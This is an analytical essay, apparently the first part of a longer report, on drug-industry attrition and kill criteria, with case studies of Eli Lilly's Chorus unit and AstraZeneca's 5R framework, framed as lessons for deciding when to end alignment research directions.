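# Kill criteria for alignment research: lessons from drug development

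## Drug attrition, kill criteria and alignment bets: the background

Most drugs that companies test in people never reach the market. The industry uses the term "attrition" for the loss of candidates between stages of development, and because of it drug companies have to keep deciding which projects to end. One tool for these decisions is the kill criterion, which is a result, date or cost, written down beforehand, at which a project ends. Alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems do what their developers intend, face a similar decision when a line of work has gone on for a while without clearly succeeding or failing.

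### The stages of drug development

Development begins with preclinical work, in which researchers study a candidate drug's effects and safety in the laboratory and in animals. If the results look good enough, the company asks a regulator, such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), for permission to test the drug in people. *Financing Innovation with Correlated Projects* (Conter and Ion, 2025) describes the three phases of clinical trials that follow. Phase I tests the drug in a small group of healthy volunteers or patients to learn whether it is safe, what range of doses is usable and how the body handles it. Phase II tests a larger group of patients to find out whether the drug works against the disease and to settle the dose. Phase III tests again whether the drug works, this time in a much larger population, compares it with standard treatment and monitors side effects. The company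 then submits all of its evidence to the regulator, which approves or rejects the drug.

Phase I mostly tests the molecule, while Phase II mostly tests the idea behind it, that acting on a given biological target will help the patient. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a 2026 review, reports that molecules found with the help of AI passed Phase I at a rate of 80 to 90%, well above the industry's historical average, but passed Phase II at about 40%, much like other drugs. The software was good at producing well-behaved molecules but no better than people at predicting whether acting on a target would help patients. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute’s Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, describes the same pattern in a small group of programmes at small companies, where 75% of AI-enabled programmes passed Phase I but had no advantage in Phase II.

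Costs rise as the trials get larger. Conter and Ion report that Phase I trials last 1.2 years on average, and Phase II and III trials about two and a half years each. The later trials also need many more patients. Phase III alone costs between $50 million and $250 million per drug, according to Epistemic AI (2026), a company that sells analysis of drug-development data. *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases* gives estimates for the total cost of a new drug that range from $318 million to $2.8 billion. Roughly three quarters of the industry's research spending goes to drugs that fail, according to a figure cited in *Need for NAMs* (Filipova, Boomgaarden and colleagues, 2026). These costs make it attractive to drop a failing drug before the expensive trials begin.

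### How many drugs succeed, and why the figures differ

For years, the usual estimate was that one in ten drugs entering Phase I would reach the market. Recent estimates range from well below that to twice as high. *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?* (Chancellor, 2024) gives the lowest estimate in the table below. *Benchmarking R&D success rates of leading pharmaceutical companies* (Schuhmacher, Hinder and colleagues, 2025) gives an estimate for large companies only.

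| Analysis | What it counts | Phase I | Phase II | Phase III | Regulator's review | Phase I to approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conter and Ion | Drug–disease pairs in the US, EU and Japan | 70% | 46.8% | 63% (with review) | – | 20.8% |
| Schuhmacher and colleagues | Active ingredients at 18 large companies, 2006–2022 | – | – | – | – | 14.3% |
| Filipova and colleagues | Candidates in published studies, 2010–2017 | – | – | – | – | about 9% |
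| Chancellor | Drug–disease pairs, 2014–2023 | 47.3% | 28.0% | 55.0% | 91.8% | 6.7% |

Conter and Ion also estimate that only 40% of programmes get through the preclinical stage, which leaves a programme entering that stage with an 8.3% chance of approval. Once trials in people begin, Phase II has the lowest success rate in both of the analyses above that give rates by phase.

Citeline sells the databases behind both the top and bottom rows, so the threefold gap between them can hardly be due to one side lacking the facts. Much of the gap comes from what the analysts count as one attempt. If a company tries a drug against five diseases and wins approval for one, Schuhmacher and colleagues, who look only for an ingredient's first approval, would record one success in one attempt. Chancellor, who counts each pairing of a drug with a disease, would record one in five. Conter and Ion also count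 pairings, but they credit each with the furthest stage that any company reached in any of their three regions, and they leave out programmes still under way. They would therefore count a drug that failed in the United States but won approval in Japan as a success. For the United States alone, their Phase III rate drops to 56.5%. The averaging method also affects the rate, since the 14.3% is the mean of 18 company rates, while dividing all 274 approvals by all 2,092 ingredients gives 13.1%.

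The overall success rate has also changed over time, falling from 10.4% to 9.6%, 7.9% and now 6.7% in successive analyses of the database that Chancellor used. The Phase I pass rate fell most, from over 75% of programmes in 2006–08 to under 40% in 2021–23. Chancellor attributes this to companies enrolling more patients in Phase I and looking there for early signs that the drug works, which leads them to stop weak candidates sooner. But Phase II and Phase III rates fell over the same years, when stopping weak candidates sooner should have raised them. The IQVIA Institute, the research arm of a health-data company, credited an improvement in productivity in 2024 to a rise in Phase III success, and Roland reports that industry-wide rates in 2025 were unchanged from 2024.

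Drug failure rates show little sign of long-term improvement. Filipova and colleagues gathered 60 estimates from 25 publications and found an average failure rate of 89.7% in the 1960s, 79.5% in the 1980s and 90.8% in the 2010s. The apparent improvement in the intervening decades is uncertain because studies of that period mostly relied on company surveys and often covered fewer than 100 drugs.

Success rates vary at least as much by disease area as they do over time. In Chancellor's data, 19.1% of programmes for blood disorders that enter Phase I win approval, compared with 4.7% for cancer and 4.5% for respiratory disease. Cancer makes up a growing share of the industry's work, which pulls the average down. A company can raise its success rate just by not developing cancer drugs, which is one reason to be careful with the range Schuhmacher and colleagues found between companies, from 8.1%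 at AbbVie to 22.8% at Amgen.

Success rates also depend considerably on how analysts count drugs that companies drop for business reasons. Conter and Ion count a programme as failing at the last stage it reached, whatever the reason it stopped. At Chancellor's rate, 28 of 100 drugs entering Phase II advance and 72 stop. If 17 of the 72 stopped for commercial or strategic reasons, roughly the share that Filipova and colleagues report across all phases, an analyst who excluded them would get a success rate of 28 out of 83, or 34%, instead of 28%.

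### Why drugs fail

Biology is the main reported cause of clinical failure. Using 36 datasets covering 1963 to 2016, *Six decades of evidence* (Filipova, Fox and colleagues, 2026) attributes about 77% of failures to a drug's lack of effect, its safety or the way the body handled it, and 23.5% to commercial, strategic, undisclosed and other reasons. For late-stage failures, it quotes an earlier breakdown by Hwang and colleagues, in which 57% of drugs failed for lack of efficacy, 17% for safety reasons and 22% for commercial reasons.

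Several of the researchers behind the 77% figure belong to organisations that campaign against animal testing or develop alternatives to it, and they read the number as a reason to improve preclinical tests. They registered their protocol in advance, and in their reply to a critic they say that they tallied the reasons companies gave, which may not be the root causes. A company may report "lack of efficacy" because its theory of the disease was wrong, but also because it chose the wrong dose or the wrong patients. This ambiguity makes it harder to learn from a failure, because a wrong theory is a reason to stop, while a wrong dose may only be a reason to run another trial.

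Removing one cause of failure does not necessarily reduce attrition, either. The same reply cites Kola and Landis's finding that failures caused by how the body handles a drug fell from about 40% of the total in 1991 to under 10% in 2000. Overall attrition did not fall in the following decade. Kola and Landis raised the possibility that the failures had merely moved elsewhere.

Epistemic AI studied 3,180 Phase II and III trials that companies ended early between 2013 and 2023. It found that business reasons, such as mergers and changes of priority, had overtaken lack of efficacy as the leading cause, and that the rate of early endings had doubled from 11% to 22%. This and the earlier evidence can both be true, because they cover different periods and a trial ending early is different from a drug failing. Many drugs fail by finishing a trial with a disappointing result, and these are never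 included in a count of terminated trials. Epistemic AI's findings suggest that a fair number of projects now end without anyone learning whether the drug worked.

Lack of money is the clearest example of a reason for termination that can be unrelated to whether the drug works. Conter and Ion found that lack of money accounted for 2.2% of terminations in 2000 and 7.8% in 2023, and that such terminations were more common when stock-market sentiment was poor.

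### What a kill criterion is

Suppose a company is developing a drug for high blood pressure. Before Phase II starts, it writes down that it will end development if, over twelve weeks, the drug doesn't lower systolic pressure by at least 5 mm Hg more than a placebo. This rule is a kill criterion because it sets a measurement, a threshold and a consequence before anyone has seen the data.

Projects have many other markers that resemble kill criteria. A milestone, such as enrolling the hundredth patient, records progress, and a team that misses one is free to decide what to do next. A deadline sets when work is due, and managers can extend it. A budget limit caps spending, and when the money runs out the work stops, however promising it was, unless someone finds more. Any of these becomes a kill criterion only if someone commits in advance to ending the project when it misses the milestone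 or deadline or exceeds the budget.

Drug trials already contain something close to a kill criterion. Every trial has endpoints, the outcomes researchers choose beforehand to judge it by, and companies commonly write a target product profile, which lists the efficacy, safety and market benchmarks a drug should meet. Yet missing an endpoint does not by itself end a project. As Conter and Ion note, companies usually weigh the result together with strategic considerations, and a company that wants to continue can try another dose or another group of patients. A kill criterion removes that discretion for the results it covers.

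### Two ways to be wrong

A team deciding whether to stop can make two mistakes.

| | The project would succeed | The project would not succeed |
|---|---|---|
| **The team continues** | Correct continuation | **False continuation:** more money and years go into a failure |
| **The team stops** | **False kill:** a project that would have worked is lost | Correct kill |

With a given test, a team can usually reduce one kind of error only by making more of the other. Suppose 100 drugs reach the end of Phase II and ten of them work. With a lenient threshold, the company advances eight of the ten, along with 27 of the 90 that do not work. With a strict threshold, it advances six that work and nine that do not. The strict threshold saves $2 billion by avoiding 20 Phase III trials at $100 million each, but it loses two more working drugs. Whether the saving justifies the loss depends on what those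 two drugs were worth. The company would need a test with better predictive validity to reduce both errors at once, meaning one whose results track the final outcome more closely across many candidates.

Under the lenient threshold, eight of 35 Phase III drugs work, a success rate of 23%. Under the strict one, six of 15 work, or 40%. The strict threshold raises the success rate but brings fewer medicines to patients. A rising success rate is therefore weak evidence of better decisions unless one also knows how many drugs the company produced and how good they were. AbbVie had the lowest success rate of the 18 companies that Schuhmacher and colleagues compared, but it also had Humira, an anti-inflammatory drug with sales of nearly $200 billion between 2002 and 2023. When a few drugs account for so much of the value, a single false kill can cost more than many false continuations.

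A false kill is also much harder to detect than a false continuation, because it generally leaves no result, while a false continuation tends to come to light eventually, often in an expensive Phase III trial. Filipova and colleagues point out that when companies abandon drugs after animal studies, nobody learns which would have worked in people. An organisation that reviews only its visible mistakes will mostly find projects it should have stopped sooner, and may conclude that it should stop more projects.

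### Alignment research as a set of bets

Some alignment research tries to work out what a model is doing from its internal activity, some looks for training methods that give models the intended goals, and some looks for ways to supervise systems whose output people cannot easily check. An alignment bet is a research direction that someone funds before anyone knows whether it can help. It uses money, computing power and several years of the researchers' time, and its success may depend on how a method performs on AI systems that do not exist yet.

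This puts an alignment team in a worse position than a drug company in at least one respect. Alignment research has no agreed counterpart to a Phase III trial, and no regulator whose approval settles whether an idea worked. A team could spend years on results that are interesting but of no practical use, or give up on a method shortly before better models or tools would have made it work, and it might not find out in either case. Can the drug industry's experience help such teams decide when to stop?

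## Eli Lilly: the argument for failing early, and a unit built to do it

Several managers at the American drug company Eli Lilly wrote one of the best-known economic arguments for ending weak projects early. By then the company had spent most of a decade running a small unit, called Chorus, that tried to do this.

### What a new drug costs

*How to improve R&D productivity* (Paul, Mytelka and colleagues, 2010) examines which parts of drug development contribute most to the cost of a new medicine. Steven Paul was president of Lilly's research laboratories. The data came from 13 large companies and Lilly's own records, according to *Time and Success Rate of Pharmaceutical R&D* (Kimmitt and Vieira, 2020).

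The calculation starts from one approved drug and works backwards. If regulators approve 91% of applications, a company has to submit 1.1 drugs to get one approval. If 70% of drugs pass Phase III, it has to put 1.6 into Phase III to have 1.1 to submit, and so on back to the laboratory. Multiplying the number of candidates at each stage by the cost per candidate, then adding up the stages, gives the cost of one new drug, including the failures along the way. IQVIA was still using broadly the same method in 2023.

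| Stage | Share that pass | Candidates entering, per approved drug | Cost per candidate | Cost per approved drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery (three steps) | 51% | 24.3 | $1–10 million a step | $219 million |
| Preclinical | 69% | 12.4 | $5 million | $62 million |
| Phase I | 54% | 8.6 | $15 million | $128 million |
| Phase II | 34% | 4.6 | $40 million | $185 million |
| Phase III | 70% | 1.6 | $150 million | $235 million |
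| Regulator's review | 91% | 1.1 | $40 million | $44 million |

About 4% of projects complete the whole process. Schuhmacher, Gassmann and Hinder (2016) report in *Changing R&D models in research-based pharmaceutical companies* that total direct spending is $873 million per drug, or $1.778 billion with the cost of capital. The cost of capital is this high because the process takes about 14 years, so money spent in the laboratory earns nothing for many years.

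The Phase II success rate affects the total more than anything else in the table. Raising it alone from 34% to 50% would cut direct spending per drug by 22%, to about $683 million, because the company would need fewer candidates at every stage up to and including Phase II. The same 16-point gain in Phase I would save about 11%, and halving the cost of every Phase III trial would save about 13%. Paul and colleagues therefore singled out attrition in Phases II and III as the main thing to fix. Before the paper appeared, Paul told an industry conference that Phase II attrition was 70 to 75% and called the Phase III figures "still pretty lousy", according to the trade publication Pink Sheet.

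### "Quick win, fast fail"

A company can find out sooner which of its drugs won't work in Phase II, even though it can't simply decide that more of them will. Paul and colleagues proposed a strategy called "quick win, fast fail", in which a company uses small, cheap studies to settle the main technical doubts about a candidate before Phases II and III. More candidates then fail early and fewer enter the large trials, but those that enter have a better chance of succeeding. The company spends what it saves on more early candidates.

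The savings from this are smaller than the 22% above might suggest. Suppose an early test halves the Phase I pass rate, to 27%, and doubles the Phase II rate, to 68%. The test doesn't make more drugs work, so the company still needs 8.6 candidates in Phase I for each approval. Only 2.3 of them enter Phase II instead of 4.6, which saves $92 million, or 11% of direct spending. But if the test adds $10 million to the cost of each Phase I candidate, the added cost offsets $86 million of those savings.

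A test that caught every drug that was going to fail in Phase II or III would be worth far more. It would save the company about $211 million per approval, and the company could spend nearly $25 million on testing each candidate before it lost money. So whether failing early saves money depends on how much the early test costs and how accurate it is, as well as on how expensive late failures are.

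### Forty years or fifteen

Early tests can also save time. Suppose a company can work on only one candidate at a time, and 1 in 10 works. If development takes four years and gives no answer until the end, the company will need ten attempts, or 40 years, on average to get a successful drug. Now suppose it has a perfect test that takes one year. It will find a drug that works in ten years, on average. If that drug then needs five more years of development, the total is 15 years. Testing and developing a successful drug takes six years instead of four, but the company gets its first one 25 years sooner on average.

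If *p* is the share of candidates that work, the expected wait is 4/*p* years without the early test and 1/*p* + 5 years with it. The early test shortens the wait as long as *p* is below 60%. Above that, there are too few failures to remove, and the longer process mostly delays drugs that would have worked anyway. At *p* = 10%, a company with twenty teams wouldn't wait 40 years for a success, but it would still use 40 team-years per success without the early test, compared with 15 with it.

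*Torching the Haystack* (Lendrem and Lendrem, 2013) made this argument with a fuller model, called Quick-Kill, and with cost and risk data from drug and biotechnology companies. It concluded that failing fast shortens the expected time to market, lowers expected costs and raises productivity. *Schrödinger's pipeline and the outsourcing of pharmaceutical innovation* (McMeekin, Lendrem and colleagues, 2020) describes a "Development Speed Paradox", in which a company lengthens the expected wait for its first approval by shortening the time its successful drugs take. In the example above, a company that dropped the one-year test and went back to the four-year process would develop each successful drug two years faster, but its expected wait for one would rise from 15 years to 40.

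McMeekin and colleagues see this in the 1990s, when drug companies halved their development times and their productivity fell. Many other things changed in that decade, so this evidence is suggestive at best. The arithmetic is sound, but it applies only where most candidates fail and where staff or money is so short that a failing project delays a better one. It also depends on a good test. A test that wrongly rejected half of the working drugs would raise the 15 years to 25.

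### How Chorus worked

Chorus began in the early 2000s as a group meant to improve Lilly's use of positron emission tomography, a scanning method that can show where in the body a drug goes. Longman reports in *Lilly's Chorus Experiment*, a 2007 trade magazine account, that Neil Bodick, a Lilly scientist, expanded it into a unit that ran its own small clinical trials. Chorus started with four drugs that Lilly had shelved. Three failed its tests, two of them so clearly that Lilly's main research organisation became willing to hand over more drugs.

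Harvard Business Review's *A More Rational Approach to New-Product Development* (2008) sets out the thinking behind the unit. It isn't a neutral source, since its authors included Bodick and Robert Armstrong, the Lilly vice president who oversaw Chorus. It criticises large companies for organising everything around launching products. While a drug is still in its first small trials, other staff are already working on its manufacture and final formulation to save time if it succeeds. Experiments in such a company tend to be progression-seeking (the article's term is "success-seeking"), meaning that people run them to move the drug to the next stage, whereas Chorus's experiments were supposed to be truth-seeking, run to find out whether the drug worked.

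Chorus took each drug only as far as proof of concept, the first small human trials showing that a drug probably works and has no obvious serious side effects. Its 24 staff, 15 of them senior scientists, worked on several drugs at once. They drew on about 50 outside experts and 75 vendors, who did most of the manufacturing, toxicology and clinical work. About 80% of the budget went to these outsiders, so few employees were left idle when a drug failed. No one at Chorus followed a drug into later stages, so nobody's next job depended on whether the drug advanced.

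The staff judged a planned experiment by how far its result would move their estimate of the drug's chance of reaching the market, in either direction. According to Longman, Chorus assumed that a new arrival had a 10% chance and designed each proof-of-concept test so that a positive result would raise this to at least 25%. This requires a test that a working drug is at least three times as likely to pass as one that doesn't work. For example, if 90% of working drugs and 30% of the others pass, then out of 100 candidates, 9 working drugs and 27 others pass, so a quarter of those that pass work. At 25%, a drug with a positive result was still more likely to fail than to succeed. The percentages were also less precise than they look, since Michael Clayman, who ran the unit, told Longman that they came from judgement and long experience of managing Lilly's portfolio.

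Chorus kept costs down by leaving out work that didn't bear on the question. It ran no two-year cancer studies in animals and did almost no work on formulation. To learn how a slow-release version of a painkiller would behave, it gave people a liquid version every half hour for six hours.

This approach doesn't suit every drug. Paul told Longman that it wouldn't work for a new kind of drug without an early measurement that predicts the final outcome. His example was heart failure, where many candidates with promising early data fail to extend patients' lives. If a mechanism was already well understood and companies were racing to file first, Chorus would probably have slowed development. Because Chorus worked apart from Lilly's main laboratories, it couldn't take on molecules with hard manufacturing problems.

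### X32 and 4AB

The Harvard Business Review article illustrates both kinds of error with drugs that Chorus handled, under the made-up names X32 and 4AB.

Lilly began work on X32, a drug for psychosis, in 2001. Three years later, brain scans showed that very little of it was reaching the central nervous system, probably too little to have any effect. The team replied that only minute amounts should be needed, and the project went on. By 2006 Lilly still didn't know whether the drug was promising, so managers passed it to Chorus. Within seven months, Chorus had run a new set of small clinical experiments and shown that the drug had no therapeutic benefit.

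The team's reply had some basis, because some drugs work at very low concentrations and a scan that measures how much of a drug reaches the brain can't by itself show how much is enough. But before the scan, the team could have written down the lowest concentration at which X32 could plausibly work and agreed to stop if the result was lower. The scan would then have served as a kill criterion. Instead, people who had already worked on the drug for three years had to interpret the result. Lilly then spent about two more years on a claim that Chorus tested in seven months.

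Lilly had stopped work on 4AB too soon. The drug had looked promising for certain neurological disorders, but the company dropped it before human trials because similar molecules had affected people's vision at therapeutic doses. Nobody had checked whether 4AB did the same. Chorus found a new biological marker to measure the drug's effect, ran several small trials and reported that 4AB caused no visual problems and would probably help patients. In March 2008 the drug was in late Phase II trials, and the article described the preliminary data as promising.

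Its later history is hard to trace because Lilly's managers didn't give its real name. Longman describes a painkiller, Chorus's first big success, that Lilly had also shelved because a related molecule was toxic. Chorus tried it on 35 healthy volunteers, using a mildly painful stimulus to make the surrounding skin more sensitive, and found that it reduced this sensitivity as effectively as gabapentin, an existing drug for nerve pain. This closely matches a study of a Lilly compound called LY545694, which Petersen, Iyengar and colleagues describe in *Safety, tolerability, pharmacokinetics, and effects on human experimental pain*. They also tested healthy volunteers with a painful stimulus, heat, and found an effect similar to gabapentin's.

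LY545694 then failed in patients. *Results from clinical trials of a selective ionotropic glutamate receptor 5 antagonist* (Chappell, Iyengar and colleagues, 2014) reports two studies, one of knee arthritis pain and one of diabetic nerve pain. Neither showed that the drug's mechanism works against chronic pain.

So 4AB was probably LY545694, and it probably didn't work. The dates leave some doubt that they were the same drug. A registry entry, *A Phase 2 Study of the Effects of LY545694, an iGluR5 Antagonist*, lists November 2008 as the start of the diabetes trial, eight months after the article described 4AB as being in late Phase II. Lilly may have run earlier trials, or 4AB may have been a different drug.

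If the match is right, 4AB was not a false kill, although Lilly had stopped it for a poor reason. Chorus was still justified in looking again, because Lilly had only assumed there would be a problem with side effects. But Chorus's early test then wrongly suggested that the drug would help patients. Reducing skin sensitivity in healthy people for a few hours is evidence that a drug affects pain signals, but only weak evidence that it will help someone whose knee has hurt for years.

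### What the results show

By the end of 2007 Chorus had taken on 19 drugs and finished its work on seven. It recommended four for full development and advised Lilly to stop the other three. According to the 2008 article, the unit used a tenth of Lilly's spending on early development but supplied a substantially larger share of the drugs heading for late Phase II, at almost twice the speed and less than a third of the cost of the usual process.

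The comparison overstates Chorus's advantage, because the usual process included work that Chorus postponed. With the painkiller, for example, Chorus spent $3.2 million and reached proof of concept in 29 months, against a Lilly average of 40. After a positive result, however, Lilly needed another 6 to 12 months to prepare a Chorus drug for the trials that regulators require. That brings the total to 35 to 41 months, so Chorus might have saved five months on a successful drug or lost one. Its clear advantage was on drugs that failed, because nobody had to do the postponed work.

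Managers at Lilly worried about this delay to winning drugs, and Clayman admitted to Longman that Chorus didn't yet have the data to answer them. No Chorus drug had reached the regulator by then, and the main research organisation had accepted only two for full development. Some of its staff may also have wondered whether their own departments needed to be so large when Chorus had only 24 people. Roche had tried similar rapid proof-of-concept testing in California in the late 1990s and given it up, and Wyeth studied Chorus but chose a different model.

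Drug Discovery News' *Chorus hits high notes for Lilly* (2010) quotes Armstrong as saying that Chorus had delivered data on 14 molecules, six of them with positive results, and had saved Lilly about $100 million. Pharmafile's *Lilly hails progress of new R&D approaches* (2011) reports 17 molecules, still with six positives. The share of positive verdicts had therefore fallen from the earlier four in seven (57%) to six in 17 (35%), although Lilly may not have defined a positive verdict the same way each time. Chorus's job was partly to find failures, so the decline doesn't count against it, but it does show how little anyone could conclude from the early numbers. Even with 17 molecules, six positives are compatible with a true rate from about 15% to 60%.

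Owens, Raddad and colleagues, who also worked for Lilly, reviewed Chorus's first ten years in *A decade of innovation in pharmaceutical R&D* (2015) and reported substantial gains in time and cost. *Open innovation and external sources of innovation* (Schuhmacher, Gassmann and colleagues, 2018) reports that 54% of Chorus's drugs succeeded in Phase II, against 29% in Lilly's traditional process, and that Chorus was 3 to 10 times as productive.

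This is better evidence than the 2008 figures, but it isn't a fair test of the method. Lilly didn't assign drugs to the two processes at random. As Armstrong said, Chorus needed drugs for which a moderate-sized trial could give a clear result, and such drugs may be easier to develop, whoever develops them. Chorus's Phase II trials also addressed a narrower question, so passing one may have meant less. A fairer comparison would follow the drugs each process approved and count how many eventually reached patients.

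Lilly's overall results don't show that Chorus worked. Schuhmacher and colleagues' 2016 review found that Lilly spent $40.2 billion on research and development between 2006 and 2014 and won US approval for four new drugs, or about $10 billion each. Of the 13 companies compared, only Abbott and its successor AbbVie spent more per drug. Chorus can hardly be blamed, since it handled a small part of Lilly's early work and most drugs approved in those years had entered development before it existed. But because drugs take so long to develop, nobody could have told from Lilly's approvals whether Chorus was working, even after ten years. In 2010 Keyur Parekh, an analyst at the bank UBS, said that neither Lilly's cost cuts nor its structural changes helped productivity.

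### What became of Chorus

At first Lilly expanded Chorus. By 2011 the company had set up a second Chorus group in Indianapolis, another in the United Kingdom, and a joint venture in India, and it planned to sell their services to outside investment funds. The next year it added a unit in Montréal as part of a partnership with the investment firm TVM Capital Life Science, Fierce Biotech reported (2012). TVM's fund bought early-stage molecules and put each into its own company, which could hire Chorus to take the molecule to proof of concept, according to the financial magazine GoingPublic.

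This changed the incentives around the unit. Inside Lilly, stopping one drug freed money and people for another. A company with a single molecule has nothing else to work on, and its owners hope to sell it. McMeekin and colleagues argue that such companies are more reluctant than large ones to end a failing project and more inclined to play down its risks. TVM's fund may have been less reluctant because it owned several of these companies and could spread its losses among them, but Chorus was now running trials for clients that would have no purpose if their drug failed.

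Chorus was still active in 2016, with about 40 staff and 15 projects, but its present status is unclear. When the venture capital firm a16z announced a more recent fund with Lilly's money, it listed Lilly's services for young biotechnology companies. The list included a development group called ExplorR&D but not Chorus. Lilly may have closed the unit, renamed it or absorbed it into something else.

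*What Do Oral Drugs Really Look Like?*, a 2025 paper, describes "fail early" as a strategy the industry has adopted. *First-in-human to proof-of-concept*, a 2026 paper, points out that small early studies can still be hard to justify inside a company because they use time and money without moving a drug closer to approval. It contrasts two drugs for chronic kidney disease. Bardoxolone methyl went forward after few studies of its mechanism and failed in Phase III, while finerenone went through many such studies and succeeded. Two drugs picked with hindsight don't prove much, but they are the kind of case Chorus's founders had in mind.

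### When a separate early stage pays

The 2008 article ends with a rule of thumb for companies thinking of copying Chorus. A separate early stage makes sense if 20 to 40% of projects advance to the late stage, 70 to 90% of those succeed on the market, and the early stage costs between a fiftieth and a fifth as much per project as the late stage. Drug development meets these conditions by the article's estimates: about 20% of projects advance, 70% of those succeed, and the early stage costs a tenth as much as the late one.

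With those estimates, suppose the early stage costs $1 million per drug and the late stage $10 million. The company would spend $100 million putting 100 drugs through the early stage and $200 million putting the 20 survivors through the late stage, and would launch 14 drugs. Sending all 100 straight into the late stage would cost $1 billion. An early stage saves money if its cost, as a fraction of the late stage's, is smaller than the fraction of projects it removes. Here the early stage costs a tenth as much as the late stage and removes four fifths of the drugs. If 90% of a company's phone designs would succeed anyway, an early stage costing a fifth as much as the late one would waste money, which is why the article advises makers of phones and software against it.

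The cost ratio varies a lot between diseases. *First-in-human to proof-of-concept* gives a median direct cost of $19 million for one of the large trials that decide approval, and an average of $157 million for complex ones such as those for heart drugs. Chorus spent $3.2 million on its painkiller, so the ratios are about 1 to 6 and 1 to 49. Heart drugs look like the best candidates for early testing on cost alone, but heart failure was Paul's example of a disease in which the early tests don't predict the outcome.

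The required success rate of 70 to 90% is meant to catch this problem, since an early stage should stop most failures. Drug development probably doesn't meet this condition. Clayman had told Longman a year earlier that most drugs with a positive result from Chorus had a 30 to 40% chance of reaching the market. In Paul and colleagues' table, even a drug that has passed Phase II has only a 64% chance of approval. An early stage could still save a lot of money at these lower rates, so the condition may be stricter than it needs to be. An alignment team would also find it hard to check, because it has no launches to count.

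A more serious gap is that the rule doesn't account for false kills. Suppose 28 of 100 drugs would succeed if the company developed them all. The early stage advances 20, of which 14 succeed, and rejects the other 14 good drugs along with the bad ones. It meets all three conditions but rejects half of the drugs that would have worked. The company wouldn't discover these false kills unless it developed some of the rejected drugs further.

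## AstraZeneca: changing the questions asked before a drug advances

Eli Lilly's Chorus took doubtful drugs away from the teams that had been working on them. AstraZeneca instead tried to change what its teams had to show before a drug could advance. It started from a review of its failures, which its scientists finished in 2011 and published as *Lessons learned from the fate of AstraZeneca's drug pipeline* (Cook, Brown and colleagues, 2014). The review covers the company's work from 2005 to 2010 on small-molecule drugs, which chemists synthesise and patients usually swallow.

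### Where the projects failed

The trade news site BioPharma Dive reports that AstraZeneca had 142 of these projects between the preclinical stage and the end of Phase II, of which 94 closed and 50 stayed active. Those add up to 144, so at least one of the numbers is slightly off.

| | AstraZeneca, 2005–2010 | Industry |
|---|---|---|
| Phase I | 59% | 48% |
| Phase II | 15% | 29% |
| Phase III | 60% | 67% |
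| Reached the market | 2% | 6% |

At these rates, out of 100 drugs entering Phase I, AstraZeneca would move 59 into Phase II and 9 into Phase III. An average company would move 48 into Phase II and 14 into Phase III. If a Phase II drug costs $40 million, as Lilly's managers assumed, AstraZeneca was spending about $267 million on Phase II for each drug that passed, compared with $138 million for the average company.

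Safety problems, mainly organ damage, ended more than half of the projects. They accounted for 62% of failures in Phase I, 35% in Phase IIa (a small first test in patients) and 12% in Phase IIb (a larger trial that settles the dose). Phase I is partly meant to find such problems, but by Phase IIa the company had already invested heavily in the drug. Across Phase II, lack of efficacy was the main cause, accounting for 65% of failures.

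*At AstraZeneca, Occasion for Introspection* (Krol, 2014) reports that in 40% of the projects that closed for lack of efficacy, the team had no clear data linking the target to the disease, or no well-validated animal model. Even in Phase IIb, over 40% of teams had "low confidence" in their target. Projects did better when human genetics linked the target to the disease; only 27% of these had failed in Phase II. Of the projects that started Phase IIb with an efficacy biomarker, a measurable sign that the drug is working, only 18% had failed.

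These last two figures look better than they are because projects still running counted as not having failed. Hindsight may also have influenced the answers, since it is easier to admit low confidence in a target after the drug has failed.

### Rewarding the number of candidates

According to the review, many teams advanced drugs despite doubting their targets because AstraZeneca judged teams by how many compounds they had in active testing. This gave them an incentive to promote any molecule that met the minimum standard.

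During the years under review, the company regarded these numbers as good news. Pharmafile's *The Pharmafocus Interview* with Jan Lundberg, then a senior research executive, presents it as progress that a record 36 candidates entered Phase I in 2007, up from 22 the year before, and that the share of candidates the company abandoned before trials fell from about 40% in 2000 to 12% in 2007. Lundberg credited earlier safety testing. He may have been partly right, but the share would also fall if a company stopped rejecting weak candidates.

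Mene Pangalos, who came from Pfizer in 2010 to run early development, described the result in pharmaphorum's *AstraZeneca now led by science, not commercial milestones, says R&D head*. AstraZeneca was among the industry's leaders in putting candidates into trials but among the worst at launching them. About half of the candidates were back-ups, molecules kept in case the lead drug failed.

Back-ups are useful only if they can succeed where the lead fails, and many of AstraZeneca's were minor variations on the lead. One project had seven back-ups, which all failed because of the same toxic effect in preclinical tests. Suppose a lead and seven back-ups each have a 10% chance of success. If their chances are independent, the chance that at least one works is 57%. If they all have the same potential flaws, it can be as low as 10%, so a manager can't judge a project's chances just by counting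 its molecules.

Pangalos called the old habit "milestone seeking" and wanted "truth seeking" instead. Chorus's founders had drawn much the same contrast. Hal Barron, then head of research at GlaxoSmithKline, described the problem in Bloomberg's *Big Pharma Grants License to Kill Drug Programs as Costs Surge*: "If you reward progression, you will get progression."

Most of this account comes from people who replaced the old management and had some reason to criticise it. But the pass rates fit the account well. A company that advances weak drugs should do better than average in Phase I and worse in Phase II, as AstraZeneca did.

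### Five questions and a culture

Cook and colleagues drew five conditions for success from the review. AstraZeneca calls these conditions the "5R framework". The questions below paraphrase a 2021 AstraZeneca brochure and the explanation in *Clinical protein science in translational medicine targeting malignant melanoma*.

| The "right" | What the team has to answer |
|---|---|
| Target | How strong is the evidence that this target plays a part in the disease? |
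| Tissue | Does enough of the drug reach the tissue where it has to act, and does it have the intended effect there? |
| Safety | Is there a clear margin between the effective dose and a harmful one, as far as tests on human-like systems can show before trials begin? |
| Patient | Which patients are most likely to benefit, and can doctors identify them? |
| Commercial potential | Does the drug offer those patients something new, and do enough of them need it? |

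Asking the patient question can save a drug as well as end one. AstraZeneca nearly made a false kill with olaparib, a cancer drug. It had written the drug off as a failure, but its scientists pressed for another look after finding that it could help patients whose tumours had a mutation in the BRCA genes. Regulators approved it for ovarian cancer in 2014.

The commercial question carries more risk. Pangalos said that at several companies, including AstraZeneca, commercial staff had persuaded scientists to aim a drug at a different disease because it could then be "a $2 billion product". The drug was often given to the wrong patients or at the wrong dose.

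Cook and colleagues added culture as a sixth factor because the questions are of little use if a team benefits from answering yes. AstraZeneca began to expect teams to explain how acting on the target would help treat the disease, and to look for biomarkers and the patients most likely to respond.

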